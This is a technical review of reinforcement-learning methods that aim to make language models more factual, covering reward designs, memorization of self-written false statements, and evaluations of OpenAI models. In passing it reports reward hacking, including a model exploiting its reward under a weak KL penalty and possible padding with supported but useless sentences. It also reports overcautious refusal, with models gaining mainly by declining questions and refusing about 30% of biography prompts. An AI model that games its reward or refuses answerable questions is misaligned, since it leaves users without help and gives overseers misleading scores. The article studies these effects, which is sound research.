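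The most useful training questions were those the model never answered correctly in 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from training on all of it. A model with a 1% chance of being right on each try still has a 28% chance of failing all 128 times. Training gives it more tries, and the reward reinforces the rare correct answers.

It is less clear why reinforcing some facts helps the model recall others. Training may teach it a general preference for what it remembers over answers that merely sound plausible. Binary RAR did not produce a similar gain when the model had to answer, perhaps because it gives "I don't know" full credit, which gives the model less incentive to find the right answer.

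Training did not consistently improve results on SimpleQA, whose questions are so hard that the original models got about 5% or less of them right. With an exact-match reward, Qwen's accuracy on Natural Questions rose only to 25.1%, because many correct answers with different wording received no reward. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach, using reinforcement learning to train the reasoning that a model writes before a closed-book answer.

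### Saying more of what the base model knows

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, from researchers at Baidu, applies the idea to long answers. Its method, KLCF, is designed to align a trained model's answers with the knowledge in its base model, the version produced by pretraining alone.

Before training, the base model answers each prompt, a program splits its answers into claims, and a larger model checks each claim against Wikipedia. The supported claims, without duplicates and unimportant ones, become a checklist for that prompt. The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a second model to estimate how likely a claim is to be true. Wikipedia therefore determines what goes on the checklist and which claims count as true. The rewards still depend on this search done before training, although the researchers describe them as free of external knowledge.

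During training, the main part of the reward is

R = ¼ · recall + ¼ · precision + ½ · truthfulness

Recall is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly. Precision is the same share, counting only the checklist facts that the answer addresses. Truthfulness is the average estimated probability that the answer's claims are true. Suppose an answer states six of ten checklist facts correctly, contradicts two and omits two, and its claims have an average probability of 0.8. Recall is 0.6, precision is 0.75 (six of the eight facts addressed) and truthfulness is 0.8. The reward is then 0.74, before smaller terms for general quality, format and length.

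These results are for the base version of Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki is a set of prompts that call for long answers, and its recall is the number of supported claims in an answer relative to a target of 32.

| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% |
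| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone made the answers more accurate but cut recall almost in half, so the model was mostly withholding claims. Adding the checklist restored the lost detail but lowered precision somewhat. The checklist contains only facts that the base model produced, so the model cannot learn other facts from this reward.

After training, the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which is closer to what people use, gave more detailed answers that were only slightly more accurate. LongWiki recall rose from 54.8% to 70.8%, but precision rose only from 54.8% to 58.0%, and FActScore from 61.1% to 65.0%. Of the methods described here, KLCF comes closest to training for internal factual consistency, but these tests check its answers against reference sources, not against each other.

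### How far memory catches up with search

RING produced the largest gains on facts the model did not already know, about 28 points for Qwen3-8B and 34 points for Qwen3-14B in English. These gains came mostly from training on the articles themselves, so they aren't evidence that a model can absorb facts by searching for them. R1-Searcher++ is a more direct attempt to make a model do this, but searching less often is only indirect evidence that the model has stored the facts.

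For facts the model already knows, recall training has the best support. Lin, Chen and colleagues' results allow a comparison with search, because they trained the same 3-billion-parameter models both ways and averaged over the same seven datasets:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None, reasoning from memory | 19.1% | 22.0% |
| Reinforcement learning from memory | 23.1% | 29.6% |
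| Search-R1, with search | 38.1% | 40.7% |

Closed-book training added 4.0 and 7.6 points, closing about 21% and 41% of the gap to Search-R1. SSRL's larger gains suggest that better ways of prompting recall could close more of the gap, but they don't remove the need for search. When Fan and colleagues replaced the passages the models had written themselves with real search results, Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 30.2% to 47.9%, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 43.1% to as low as 35.5%. A model trained on its own passages therefore does not always make good use of real ones.

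Rewarding a model for skipping searches has not clearly improved its memory. For closed-book answers, the useful part of AdaSearch is its first stage, in which the model practices answering both with and without search. After that stage, the model was about as accurate from memory as one trained only closed-book, and about as accurate with search as Search-R1. A developer who wants both skills can therefore train on both kinds of rollout, and has little reason to expect practice with search alone to improve recall.

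## How reward can teach a model its own false statements

Reinforcement learning can make both true and false statements easier for a model to recall. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an outcome reward depends only on the answer. When the answer is right, the update reinforces every token of the rollout, including any false statements in the reasoning. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) found that models retain these false statements.

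### One false statement through one update

In one of their examples, the question is which island separates the two largest waterfalls at Niagara. The model's reasoning first listed the two largest as "probably the Horseshoe and the Bridal Veil Falls", then corrected this to the Horseshoe and American Falls. It later included the false claim that the Niagara Falls Suspension Bridge connects to Goat Island, which was never corrected. The bridge of that name crossed the river downstream. The final answer, "Goat Island", is correct.

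Suppose this was one of two right answers in a group of eight. GRPO then gives every token in the rollout an advantage A of +1.73. Suppose also that, just before writing "Bridal Veil", the model gave that name a probability of 30%, "American" 60%, and everything else 10%. Treating each name as one token, the update changes the model's internal score z for each option by

Δz = η · A · (1 − p) for the option it wrote

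Δz = −η · A · p for every other option

where p is the option's probability and η is the step size. With η = 0.1, which exaggerates the effect of one update, "Bridal Veil" rises from 30% to 35% and "American" falls from 60% to 55%. At this point in the text, a reward for a correct answer has made a true statement less likely.

The correction also has an advantage of +1.73, but that mainly makes the model more likely to write "American Falls" after it has already made the mistake. It doesn't undo the increase in the probability of the mistake itself.

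A false statement in one of the six rollouts with wrong answers has an advantage of −0.58, so the update makes it less likely. If all eight rollouts contained the same false statement at the same point, the effects would cancel out. But long reasoning varies, and a particular false statement may appear in only one rollout. Whether training strengthens it then depends on whether that rollout happened to end with the right answer.

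### Measuring what the model retains

Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models: four Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, Olmo-3-7B-Think and OLMoE-1B-7B. For TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, they started from the models as released. For QuALITY, which has questions about 265 books and articles, they first trained base models on the texts, then asked the questions closed-book, giving only the title and author. Each dataset supplied 3,609 training questions and 1,000 held-out ones. Training made one pass through the questions, with eight rollouts per question and no KL penalty.

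The researchers randomly picked one right answer from each group that contained both right and wrong answers, and had GPT-4.1 mini find a false statement in the reasoning that led to it. For QuALITY, GPT-4.1 mini compared the reasoning with the original text, and for TriviaQA, it searched the web. It then turned the false statement into a multiple-choice question with three other plausible options. For example, if a model had written that Mount Everest is in Arizona, the question would be where Everest is, with Arizona as one option.

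Recall of a false statement h is 1 if the model picks it and 0 otherwise. The memorization score is

m(h) = (average recall of h at later checkpoints) − (recall of h just before the update)

The researchers compared the starting model with eight checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from across the training run. A positive score means that the model picks the false statement more often after training on it.

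Recall could also rise for other reasons, since reinforcement learning tends to make a model favor its likeliest answers more strongly. As a control, the researchers collected false statements from reasoning about the held-out questions, which training never rewarded. They also collected some from rollouts that ended in a wrong answer. These are the average scores over the six models, in percentage points:

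| Source of the false statement | QuALITY | TriviaQA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers in training | +5.66 | +4.01 | +4.83 |
| Held-out questions | +0.47 | −0.13 | +0.17 |
| Wrong answers in training | −0.17 | −1.98 | −1.08 |

Every model had a positive score for statements from right answers on both datasets, ranging from 3.19 to 6.88. On QuALITY, for example, Qwen3-4B picked these statements 69.8% of the time before the update and 75.7% afterwards. On TriviaQA, its rate rose from 35.1% to 38.3%. Training with PPO instead of GRPO gave similar scores. After a second training pass, the models generally continued to pick the false statements about as often.

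The last row is good evidence that the reward causes the effect, because those statements also came from training rollouts and differed mainly in how the rollout ended. It also shows that training weakens some false statements while strengthening others, so we can't conclude from the scores that a model ends up with more false beliefs overall. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose over two passes, by an average of 8.9 points on QuALITY and 3.2 on TriviaQA.

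Still, right rollouts contain many false statements that reward could reinforce. GPT-5.1 mini labeled between 27% and 55% of the sentences in a sample of right rollouts false, depending on the model and dataset. The TriviaQA labels are less certain because GPT-5.1 mini made them without searching the web.

### Retractions, hard questions and abstention

Retracting a false statement barely helped. On TriviaQA, the average score was 3.8 points for statements that the model later retracted and 3.9 for those it did not, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. We would expect this from the Niagara example, where the correction does not reverse the update to the mistake. One of the researchers checked 200 labels and found that 87% of the "retracted" labels and 91% of the others were correct, so labeling errors could hide only a small part of any difference.

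Memorization was generally strongest on hard questions, where few of the eight answers were right. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest this is because GRPO gives rare successes larger advantages. *Beyond Reasoning* found that hard questions also produced most of the improvement in recall. Its models answered without writing reasoning, so they had no intermediate statements to memorize. That may be a safer way to practice recall, although neither study compared memorization with and without reasoning.

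The researchers also replaced one of the wrong options with "None of the above". After training had rewarded a false statement, the models chose this option 7.23 points less often on average, and the rate fell for every model on both datasets. For statements from held-out questions, the average change was only 0.07 points. For statements from wrong answers, the models chose "None of the above" more often than before. An outcome reward therefore favors guessing in general and also makes a model less likely to reject particular false statements that it has written.

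### What the multiple-choice test leaves open

Atmakuru and Goyal caution that a model may pick a false statement from a list but not write it in its own answers. They use the test to detect changes in recall, not to estimate how often users would see the false statement.

The options also affect the results. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the wrong options for QuALITY without seeing the original text, and in a manual check none of them was the true answer. A model choosing between four false options may pick its own earlier statement because no other option is better, which helps explain why recall was already 61% to 80% before the update. In TriviaQA, the true answer appeared among the options in 39 of 200 questions checked. On those 39, the model chose the true answer 27 times before the first pass of training and 15 times after it, while it chose its own false statement 8 times before and 14 times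 after. In this small sample, false statements displaced correct answers that the model had been able to recognize.

In a second test, closer to free writing, the researchers measured the probability that the model would generate each false statement when given the original question. This probability rose sharply after the update for statements from right answers, with no comparable rise for the held-out ones. The researchers did not count how often these statements appeared in the models' final answers.

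A weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) reduced the average score on QuALITY only from 5.66 to 5.14, and it was not tested on TriviaQA. The model in the Binary RAR experiments exploited its reward at the same β but not at a higher one, so a stronger penalty might also reduce memorization.

### Whether search would prevent it

None of these models could search during training, so the results may not apply to search agents. Search training should reduce the problem, because a model that retrieves relevant passages should need to guess less. The trainer also masks retrieved passages, so reward does not directly reinforce a false sentence from a web page.

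But the mask does not cover the model's own reasoning. When the model invents a fact that no passage supports, the situation is much like the one Atmakuru and Goyal studied. In the SOAR experiments, Search-R1 fabricated evidence even in some rollouts that ended in right answers. Some of those fabrications were probably true, but training would have reinforced the false ones too. Search-R1's main results also used PPO, which did not prevent memorization in the closed-book experiments.

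In SSRL, masking the search results that the model wrote for itself improved its scores. This may be because the mask stopped the model from memorizing its own errors, but the experiment did not test this. One could test it directly by collecting false statements from successful search rollouts and asking the model about them with the search engine turned off.

### Checking claims in the reasoning

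An obvious remedy is to score the reasoning as well as the answer. This differs from rewarding a model for matching its answer to a declared source, because the grader checks the individual statements made along the way. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, split the reasoning into claims and compare them with a knowledge source. In the current version of the method, the reward is the sum of three parts:

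- +1 for the right format and −1 for the wrong one
- +2 for a right answer, +1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer
- the share of claims in the reasoning that the source supports, from 0 to 1

A right answer with half its claims supported earns 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5, and a wrong answer with all its claims supported earns 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. In a group with two rollouts of each kind, the right answers have an advantage of +1, and so does every false statement in their reasoning. The claim check lowers the reward for a rollout with false statements, but those statements still get the same advantage as the rest of the rollout. That advantage is negative only when the other rollouts earn more on average, as when every answer is right and the other rollouts have more of their claims supported.

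On SimpleQA, KnowRL reduced the share of wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7%, while the share of questions the model declined rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. These figures imply that the model answered about 1.7% correctly before and after, so the improvement came from declining more often. The reward encourages this because, if the reasoning is equally well supported either way, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds.

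The method also requires splitting and checking the reasoning of every rollout, which is slow for the same reasons as claim-level scoring of answers. Two other teams used KnowRL as a baseline and often found it no better than GRPO with an ordinary reward, although they may not have tuned it as carefully as their own methods.

### Scoring each step

Two teams each published a step-level method called FaithRL in February 2026. Both methods give the model documents along with the question and check its reasoning against those documents, so they test how well the model uses a text rather than what it remembers.

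In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) give every token −1 if the final answer is wrong. If it is right, they reward each sentence of the reasoning separately, with +1 if a small checking model finds that the text supports it and −1 if not. A false sentence therefore gets a negative reward even when the final answer is right.

A model could exploit this by adding sentences that are supported but useless. The researchers therefore deduct 0.2 the first time a sentence closely repeats an earlier one, 0.4 the second time, and so on, and also penalize repeated phrases. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the program cuts the rollout there and has the model try again from the last supported sentence. This lets the trainer compare two continuations of the same reasoning.

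These are averages over five datasets. "Supported" is the share of final answers that a judge found the text to support. F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer.

| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B supported | F1 | Qwen3-1.7B supported | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 | 90.1% | 69.3 |
| GRPO, answer reward only | 77.3% | 38.7 | 81.8% | 69.9 |
| FaithRL (Nie and colleagues) | 79.8% | 62.3 | 91.5% | 73.7 |

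Ordinary GRPO made the smaller model's final answers better supported but its reasoning less so. With FaithRL, the share of unsupported sentences in reasoning that led to right answers on the NewsQA dataset fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. When FaithRL did not restart rollouts after an error, only 67.2% of the model's answers were supported, about the same as with no training.

Even with the checking, training Qwen3-1.7B took fewer GPU hours with FaithRL (29.3) than with ordinary GRPO (35.6), because the model trained with FaithRL generated only about an eighth as many tokens.

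Nie and colleagues also ran the test that comes closest to measuring memorization. They collected unsupported statements the original models had made before giving right answers, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about them. The original R1-Distill model gave supported answers to 40.5% of these questions, compared with 52.9% after ordinary GRPO and 65.5% after FaithRL. If GRPO had mainly taught the model its own errors, we might have expected the trained model to do worse than the original. But GRPO had not necessarily rewarded these statements, since they came from before training, and the model was given the text when it answered.

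*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) filters which steps receive a rollout's advantage, instead of giving each sentence a separate reward. If the advantage is positive, only steps that the evidence supports receive it, so unsupported statements get no credit. If it is negative, only unsupported steps receive it, so supported steps get no penalty. The answer reward also penalizes wrong answers, using weights based on how often the original model was right and wrong.

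During training, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, while ordinary GRPO did not meaningfully improve it. Averaged over three datasets, the full method gave 82.4% right answers and 7.3% wrong ones, compared with 82.8% and 14.4% for GRPO. The filter alone gave 77.8% right and 12.0% wrong, so much of the improvement came from combining it with the new answer reward. The method added 13.7% to GPU hours. It also needs training questions with labeled evidence, which most factual questions lack, and it does not reward true statements that fall outside that evidence.

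### Crediting individual facts

A sentence can contain both true and false claims, so *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to the words that express each claim. GPT-4o splits the reasoning into claims and marks the words each one came from. A checking model then scores how well the evidence supports each claim, from r = −1 to r = 1.

Because checkers make mistakes, the method also estimates how far to trust each score. It removes the most relevant sentence from the evidence and runs the check again. If the score changes by Δ, the claim's weight is

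w = sigmoid((Δ − 0.16) / 0.2)

where the sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The claim's words then receive the advantage

A_claim = (1 − w) · A + w · r · |A|

where A is the ordinary GRPO advantage of the rollout. The idea is that a verdict based on real evidence should change when that evidence disappears. In a pilot study with human labels, three different checkers were indeed more accurate on claims where the score changed more.

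Suppose a rollout with A = +1.73 contains a false claim with r = −0.8 and w = 0.7. The claim's words receive 0.3 × 1.73 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 1.73 = −0.45, so training discourages the claim even though the answer was right.

The formula works less well for claims the model made up entirely. If no sentence in the evidence mentions a claim, the checker may give it a score of −1 both before and after the removal. Then Δ = 0, w = 0.31, and the claim's words receive 0.69 × 1.73 − 0.31 × 1.73 = +0.66. Training still reinforces the false claim, at a little over a third of full strength. During training, only 10.7% of claims received an update in the opposite direction from the rest of their rollout, and that figure includes true claims in failed rollouts.

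These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B. SimpleQA is an F1 score, TruthfulQA and HalluQA measure the share of truthful answers to misleading questions, and MATH-500 measures accuracy in mathematics:

| Training | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, answer and format reward | 2.52 | 42.6% | 22.7% | 53.2% |
| KnowRL | 2.42 | 42.0% | 20.7% | 51.8% |
| FaithRL (Gui and colleagues) | 2.63 | 43.3% | 23.1% | 53.8% |
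| FARCA | 3.56 | 45.4% | 25.8% | 63.2% |

FARCA did best on all four factuality tests, but the model still failed nearly every SimpleQA question. Removing either the word-level credit or the reliability weights lowered the average score on the four tests by about one point, from 25.4 to 24.4. The ten-point gain in mathematics is larger than any of the gains in factuality, which is odd because Xie and colleagues used standard GRPO for the mathematics problems. Something other than the credit for facts may therefore have contributed to the results.

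The method is also expensive to run. The 2,000 factual training questions, with six rollouts each, produce 12,000 pieces of reasoning. GPT-4o must process every sentence that contains a checkable claim, and the checker must run twice on each claim.

### Untested against memorization

None of these methods has been tested on the memorization effect itself. All four came out before Atmakuru and Goyal published their study, which discusses process rewards only as a possible remedy. The reward designs do suggest what to expect for a false statement in a successful rollout:

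| Method | Credit for the false statement |
|---|---|
| GRPO with an answer reward | The rollout's full positive advantage |
| KnowRL | The rollout's advantage, usually somewhat reduced |
| FaithRL (Gui and colleagues) | None, if the checker catches it |
| FaithRL (Nie and colleagues) | A reward of −1, if the checker catches it |
| FARCA | Positive or negative, depending on the checker's score and the weight |

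Recall of a false statement could rise even if the statement receives no direct credit, because training on other text changes the same weights. Measuring this effect would require running the multiple-choice test on models trained with each method.

Statements that the model later retracts are harder to handle. The reasoning about Niagara reached the right pair of waterfalls, but a checker that reads one sentence at a time would still mark the first attempt as false. Atmakuru and Goyal warn that penalizing every false statement might discourage models from trying out ideas and correcting them, which helps in mathematics and programming. Developers could limit the checks to factual questions, as Xie and colleagues do, but the same weights produce both kinds of reasoning, so models might become less willing to try out ideas in mathematics too.

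## Whether the gains hold outside the training conditions

A reward can score only the answers a model gives during training. Afterwards, people ask the model about other subjects and about events more recent than its training data, word their questions differently, and ask follow-up questions. Developers may also connect it to a search engine it has never used, or run it without one. Gains on the training prompts may not carry over to all of these situations.

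Several of the experiments above tested changes of this kind, and two more studies cover some of the changes those experiments left out. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to give both short and long answers. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested finished models, including commercial ones, in conversations with follow-up questions.

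| What changed | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New questions | *Beyond Reasoning* | Accuracy from memory rose by about 10 points on three datasets, but not on SimpleQA |
| Obscure subjects | Binary RAR | The model gave fewer wrong answers but knew no more |
| Long answers after training on short ones | *DR Tulu* | A Search-R1 model averaged 14.9 on long reports, compared with 65.6 for a model trained to write them |
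| Short and long answers | Wang and colleagues | Both improved, after training on both |
| Search removed | *FLAME* | Preferring answers written with retrieval made the model less accurate from memory |
| A different search engine | Jin and colleagues | Switching from BM25 to Google raised one score from 28.0% to 49.6% |
| Evidence missing | *EchoSpec* | An agent trained to abstain almost never did |
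| Several turns | Fan and colleagues | Hallucinations became more common in later turns, except in coding |
| Different instructions | Wang and colleagues | Refusals stopped when the prompt no longer invited them |
| Later facts | *RING* | Accuracy rose from 6.8% to 35.1%, after training on articles containing the facts |

### From short answers to long ones

Wang and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B. For short questions, a right answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. Refusing therefore earned more on average only when the model had less than a 10% chance of being right. A quarter of the mathematics problems had no solution, which gave the models practice in refusing.

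The long questions came in two kinds. For some, the model had a document in its prompt. For others it answered from memory, and only the grader saw the relevant search results. The reward for both was

R = C − 0.2 · F − 0.2 · D

C is 1 if the documents support every claim in the answer and 0 otherwise. Binary RAR is similar, but it doesn't fail an answer for claims the documents don't mention. F is 1 if the text is garbled or repetitive. D is 0 for a rich answer, 0.5 for one with some extra information, and 1 for one that gives only what the question requires. A minimal answer without errors earns 0.8 and a rich one earns 1, so a model that is sure of the minimal answer should add detail only if the added detail has less than a 20% chance of containing a mistake.

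These are the results for Qwen3-4B on short questions, answered from memory:

| Test | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, before | 33.7% | 65.9% | 0.4% |
| TriviaQA, after | 45.4% | 28.9% | 25.7% |
| SimpleQA, before | 2.7% | 70.6% | 26.7% |
| SimpleQA, after | 1.8% | 13.0% | 85.2% |

The training questions included TriviaQA's training set but not SimpleQA. The model's share of right answers rose by 11.7 points on new TriviaQA questions, though some of that gain may come from learning to phrase answers the way the test requires. On SimpleQA, its share of right answers fell slightly. The model carried over its habit of refusing to SimpleQA, but not any improvement in recall. MiMo-7B followed the same pattern. Its wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 51.1% to 14.2%, while its right answers stayed at about 2%.

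The models also learned to refuse before they learned to answer more questions correctly. In MiMo's training, the hallucination rate on TriviaQA fell steeply in the first 40 steps, but most of the gain in accuracy came later. A developer who stops training early would mainly get a more cautious model.

Multiplying the number of claims in the long answers by the share that were correct gives these averages per answer:

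| Test | Correct claims, before | Correct claims, after | False claims, before | False claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (biographies) | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| LongFact (people, places and concepts) | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

On LongFact, where nine in ten claims were already correct, the model made six fewer correct claims and two fewer false ones. The biographies had more correct claims and fewer false ones, but each test used only 100 prompts. These figures also come from a version of the model whose reward covered a summary of its reasoning. A version rewarded for the answer alone made only 2.7 correct claims per biography.

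The trained Qwen models refused to write about 30% of the biographies, which Wang and colleagues interpret as caution carried over from short questions to long ones. But the reward for long answers also encourages caution, because a single unsupported claim reduces C to 0. Since the models were trained on both kinds of question at once, the experiment can't show which kind led them to refuse. Finding out would require training a model on short questions only and testing it on long ones.

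Refusals also raise the share of biographies without an error, because the test counts an answer with no claims as free of errors. That share rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but if about 30% of the answers were refusals, only about 14% contained claims that were all correct.

Training did not consistently lower mathematics scores. MiMo's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 49.2% to 65.0%, while Qwen's stayed at 62.5% on that competition and fell slightly on the 2025 one. The training data included ordinary mathematics problems, so these results don't show how factual training alone would affect mathematics performance.

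### Changing the wording

In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to questions without an answer, and the other half did not. When Wang and colleagues removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. It had learned to refuse when told to, which is much less useful than recognizing that a question has no answer. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the text they add to every conversation.

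This experiment changed the instructions but not the questions. Testing internal factual consistency would require asking the same question in several ways, as Faghih and colleagues did with 13 models, and comparing the answers before and after factuality training.

A model's accuracy doesn't show how often rewording a question changes whether the model gets it right. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly under either of two wordings. The first gets the same questions right under both. The second's correctness under one wording is independent of its correctness under the other, so it gets 36% of questions right under both, 16% wrong under both, and 48% right under only one.

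A model that answers one wording of a question and refuses another has not contradicted itself, but a user who chose the second wording would not get the answer. A useful test would count these cases separately from contradictions. Otherwise a model could appear more consistent just because it refuses more often.

### GPT-5 with browsing on and off

OpenAI tested GPT-5's reasoning model on long-form prompts from FActScore and LongFact, with and without web browsing. In both settings, the model made less than a fifth as many factual errors as its predecessor, o3, so the gain did not depend on having a browser during the test.

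The closed-book results on SimpleQA look very different. SimpleQA is a set of hard factual questions, each with a short answer that is not supposed to change over time. OpenAI reports the share of questions answered correctly and the share answered wrongly, which it calls the hallucination rate. The last column is the remainder, and consists mainly of abstentions:

| Model, without web access | Right | Wrong | Neither |
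|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

GPT-5 gave only 13% fewer wrong answers than o3, and nearly all of that reduction came from abstaining more often. The smaller model reduced wrong answers by much more, but also by abstaining, and it gave slightly fewer right answers than its predecessor.

One explanation for the contrast is that a long answer lets the model choose its claims. When asked for a biography, it can leave out a date of birth it isn't sure of, but a SimpleQA question may be about that date. A model that gets better at choosing what to say can therefore make far fewer errors in biographies while answering hardly any more questions correctly. This happened with Binary RAR, which left closed-book accuracy almost unchanged when the model had to answer.

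The difficulty of the questions may also matter. LongFact covers subjects that the web documents well, and Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models can reach a hallucination rate of about 1% on it even without browsing. GPT-5 may have become better at recalling well-documented facts without improving on the obscure ones in SimpleQA. Researchers could separate the explanations by turning the false claims in o3's long answers into short questions for GPT-5. Mostly correct answers would mean that GPT-5 has better recall, while mostly wrong answers or refusals would mean that it has only learned to leave such claims out.

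Adding search made far more difference on SimpleQA than replacing o3 with GPT-5. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5's reasoning model with web search, while OpenAI reports 55% without it. About 3% of the benchmark's questions may be faulty, so a model with search has little room left to improve.

SimpleQA also can't test facts that change after training, because its answers are meant to stay the same. When Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna about changed facts without giving it tools, it declined many of the questions, but most of the answers it gave were wrong. Recognizing that a fact is obscure seems to be a different skill from recognizing that it may be out of date, and a reward based on a fixed set of pages would mostly train the first.

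#### Why the cause remains unclear

OpenAI has not published the rewards or prompts it used to make GPT-5 more factual, or a comparison with the same model trained without them. GPT-5 also differs from o3 in other ways that could affect factuality, such as its training data. The browsing-off result shows that the finished model makes fewer errors from memory on these prompts, but it doesn't show whether the improvement came from search in the rollout, search in the reward or something else.

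The size of the gain also depended on the prompts. On prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on, GPT-5's share of false claims was 65% lower than o3's. The reduction was larger on LongFact and FActScore. GPT-5 also gave 78% fewer responses with at least one major factual error, so it reduced serious errors more than errors in general.

### When the grader also searches

The grader in the browsing-on and browsing-off tests was o3. It listed the claims in each response, then used its browser to check them in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. For the ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI also used a model with web access as the grader, and its verdicts matched those of people on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to be right and had caught errors that people missed.

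A 25% disagreement rate sounds large enough to make a fivefold difference meaningless. However, if the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models, it will usually make the difference look smaller. Suppose 10% of one model's claims are false and 2% of another's are, and the grader catches 80% of false claims but also rejects 5% of true ones. The measured rates are

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%

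0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.5%

A true ratio of five to one appears as less than two to one. OpenAI's grader measured a ratio above five, so it must either have rejected few true claims or have made different mistakes on the two models.

The second possibility is worrying because a model trained against a grader that searches the web can learn to make claims that search results readily confirm, as may have happened with VeriScore. A final test that also uses a searching model may miss the same false claims and confirm the same safe ones. Suppose that in the example above the grader rejects 5% of the first model's true claims but only 1% of the second's, because the second model has learned wording that matches web pages. The measured rates are then 12.5% and 2.6%, a ratio of almost five. The better-matched wording has cut the second model's measured rate by more than half, with no change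 in the grader or in how many claims are false.

OpenAI has not said that it trained GPT-5 with a grader of this kind, so this is a reason for caution, not a finding. People could check a random sample of claims from both models, without knowing which model wrote each one, to see whether the grader's errors differ between the models. An overall agreement rate can't show this because it averages the errors together.

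### OpenAI's models in 2026

OpenAI has since reported further gains on tests that it built from difficult prompts. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) used conversations in which people had flagged errors by earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors overall than GPT-5.5 and was much less likely to repeat the flagged error. It must therefore have made new errors in place of some of the old ones.

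A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that an updated version of Sol for ChatGPT had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on three sets of prompts: requests for many facts, prompts with previously flagged errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The cheaper Luna model's error rates were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30% lower on the other two sets, so the gain depends on the subject even within one company's tests.

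These gains are much larger than July's, but they are measured against a different model. OpenAI's standard in July was GPT-5.5, while the comparison here is with GPT-5.5 Instant, the faster model that people had been using in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations, especially at settings with little reasoning. OpenAI warns that error rates on such conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. The comparison may also favor new models, because the test consists of conversations on which an older model failed. A new model that was equally accurate overall but made different mistakes would appear to do better than the older one.

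OpenAI describes none of these 2026 factuality tests as closed-book, so they don't show whether the 2025 pattern has changed. One result from September comes from tasks that would normally need a search tool, which OpenAI had made unavailable. OpenAI counted how often the models' final message failed to acknowledge that the tool was missing. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was ten times that of GPT-6 Astra.

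This test resembles the broken-tools training that OpenAI used for GPT-5. OpenAI says it built some of the card's other tests after Astra's training finished, but it doesn't say so about this one. The result is good evidence that the model has learned to admit that a tool is missing, but it doesn't show whether the model could have answered the question correctly from memory.

### Conversations with follow-up questions

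The rewards described earlier generally score one answer to one prompt, while HalluHard tests models in three-turn conversations. Each conversation opens with one of 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines or coding. Another language model then writes two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far.

Outside coding, each prompt tells the model to cite a source for its factual claims. The judge, which uses GPT-5 mini, looks for the source and reads its full text, including PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source does not support the claim. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but falsely claimed that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper says that answers should not change over time.

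For coding, the judge looks for invented packages, imports and functions. The table shows the share of responses that contained one, and for the other subjects the share of claims that were hallucinated:

| Model | Search | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | No | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | Yes | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
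| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Opus's average rate. GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases and Opus's rate on coding were worse with search, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases varied more than that when Fan and colleagues changed only its reasoning effort. It was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

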